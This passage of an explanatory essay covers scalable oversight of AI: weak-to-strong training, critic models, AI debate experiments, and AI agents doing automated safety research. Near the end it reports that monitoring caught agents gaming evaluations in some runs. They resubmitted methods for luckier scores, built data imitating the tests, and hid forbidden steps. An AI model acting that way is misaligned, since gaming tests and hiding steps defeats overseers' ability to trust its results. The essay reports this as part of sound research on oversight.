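In the bus example, the moody raters had an average squared error of 25, but passed on only 9 of it to the student. Suppose another group of raters is never moody but always recommends a speed 4 miles an hour too high. Their average squared error is only 16, but the student can reproduce all of it. A student trained by these more accurate raters would have an error of 16 instead of 9, and would drive past buses faster.

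Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels, and the teachers' error had two parts, 4 and 1. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it inherited only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than its teachers', if it inherited only the larger part.

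They also prove that unlabelled data can't always show which teacher to use. Two situations can have the same scenes, the same teachers' answers and the same trained students, yet require opposite choices. In such cases, a developer needs some correct labels. The number depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the student's size, so a modest number may be enough. These results apply only to students whose answers are a linear function of the labels, which excludes most ways of training an entire neural network.

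### Do weak models make human mistakes?

All these experiments use a weak model in place of a person. Burns and colleagues give two reasons this may make the results too optimistic.

A strong model may find human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's mistakes. In the experiments, larger student models reproduced fewer of the errors made by the small models that taught them than smaller students did. But the students had been trained on a vast amount of human writing and far less text, if any, by small language models. A model that has learned to predict what people write can probably predict their misconceptions too.

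The other problem is that the students' original training already included many correct answers written by people. A system with abilities beyond any human's would have no such answers to learn from. The photograph experiment avoids this problem, since its student's original training used no labels, but its teacher was still a machine. To test the resemblance more directly, Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds label data for a strong model.

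Whether a driving model becomes safer than the humans it learns from probably depends on the kind of error they make. Cameras facing the road don't show that a driver is reading a message, so the late braking that results looks nearly random to a model trained on the recordings. Following too closely is easy to predict from the traffic and very common in recordings of human driving. If raters also approve of it, the model will easily learn their mistake.

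### Giving the judge an assistant

Developers can also try to improve the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had a language model write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

OpenAI later trained a critic model to find bugs in computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid people to insert bugs into code and describe them, which gave the critic examples to learn from. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

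False alarms matter a great deal when real faults are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 driving clips contain a real danger. A rater working alone spots 30 of them and wrongly flags 10 safe clips, so 75% of the flags are correct. With a critic's help, the rater spots 45 but also flags 95 safe clips, so only 32% are correct. A policy trained on the second set of ratings would learn about more real dangers, but might also learn to brake when there is no danger.

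Debate gives the judge a second assistant with a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person picks the winner. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, making honesty the best strategy even when the judge knows less than the debaters.

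Most tests have used questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, but only 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The single adviser is a simple example of misleading help, since nobody points out what the adviser left out.

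Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

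These judges lacked information, but could understand it once someone quoted it to them. Debate may help less when the judge lacks ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker models as judges. The judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but not consistently better than when they answered alone. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that showing people one written argument for each side didn't help them answer hard reading questions.

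An assistant should help a rater judge driving most when it points to something the rater can check, such as a cyclist visible for half a second in the rear camera. It would help less with whether slowing beside an empty bus was worth the three-second delay, because two debaters could argue about that without either saying anything false.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Developers have started to use AI agents for safety research, so someone has to judge the agents' work. Judging is easiest on problems where a test can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

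Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, and looked at the resulting scores before trying again. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. For each safety test, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

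The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, instead of 50%. An agent that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on another test that the agents didn't know about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

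The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so it was partly luck. Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, where agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but any cheating the monitoring missed would still be in the results.

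Here the judge was a set of tests that people had chosen, so no one had to recognise a good idea before trying it. Many questions in safety research have no such test. One is which research proposals are worth pursuing, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examines whether models can tell. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only preferences they felt strongly about.

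Baig and colleagues estimate that even after this filtering, a human researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance, since random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%.

TASTE treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.
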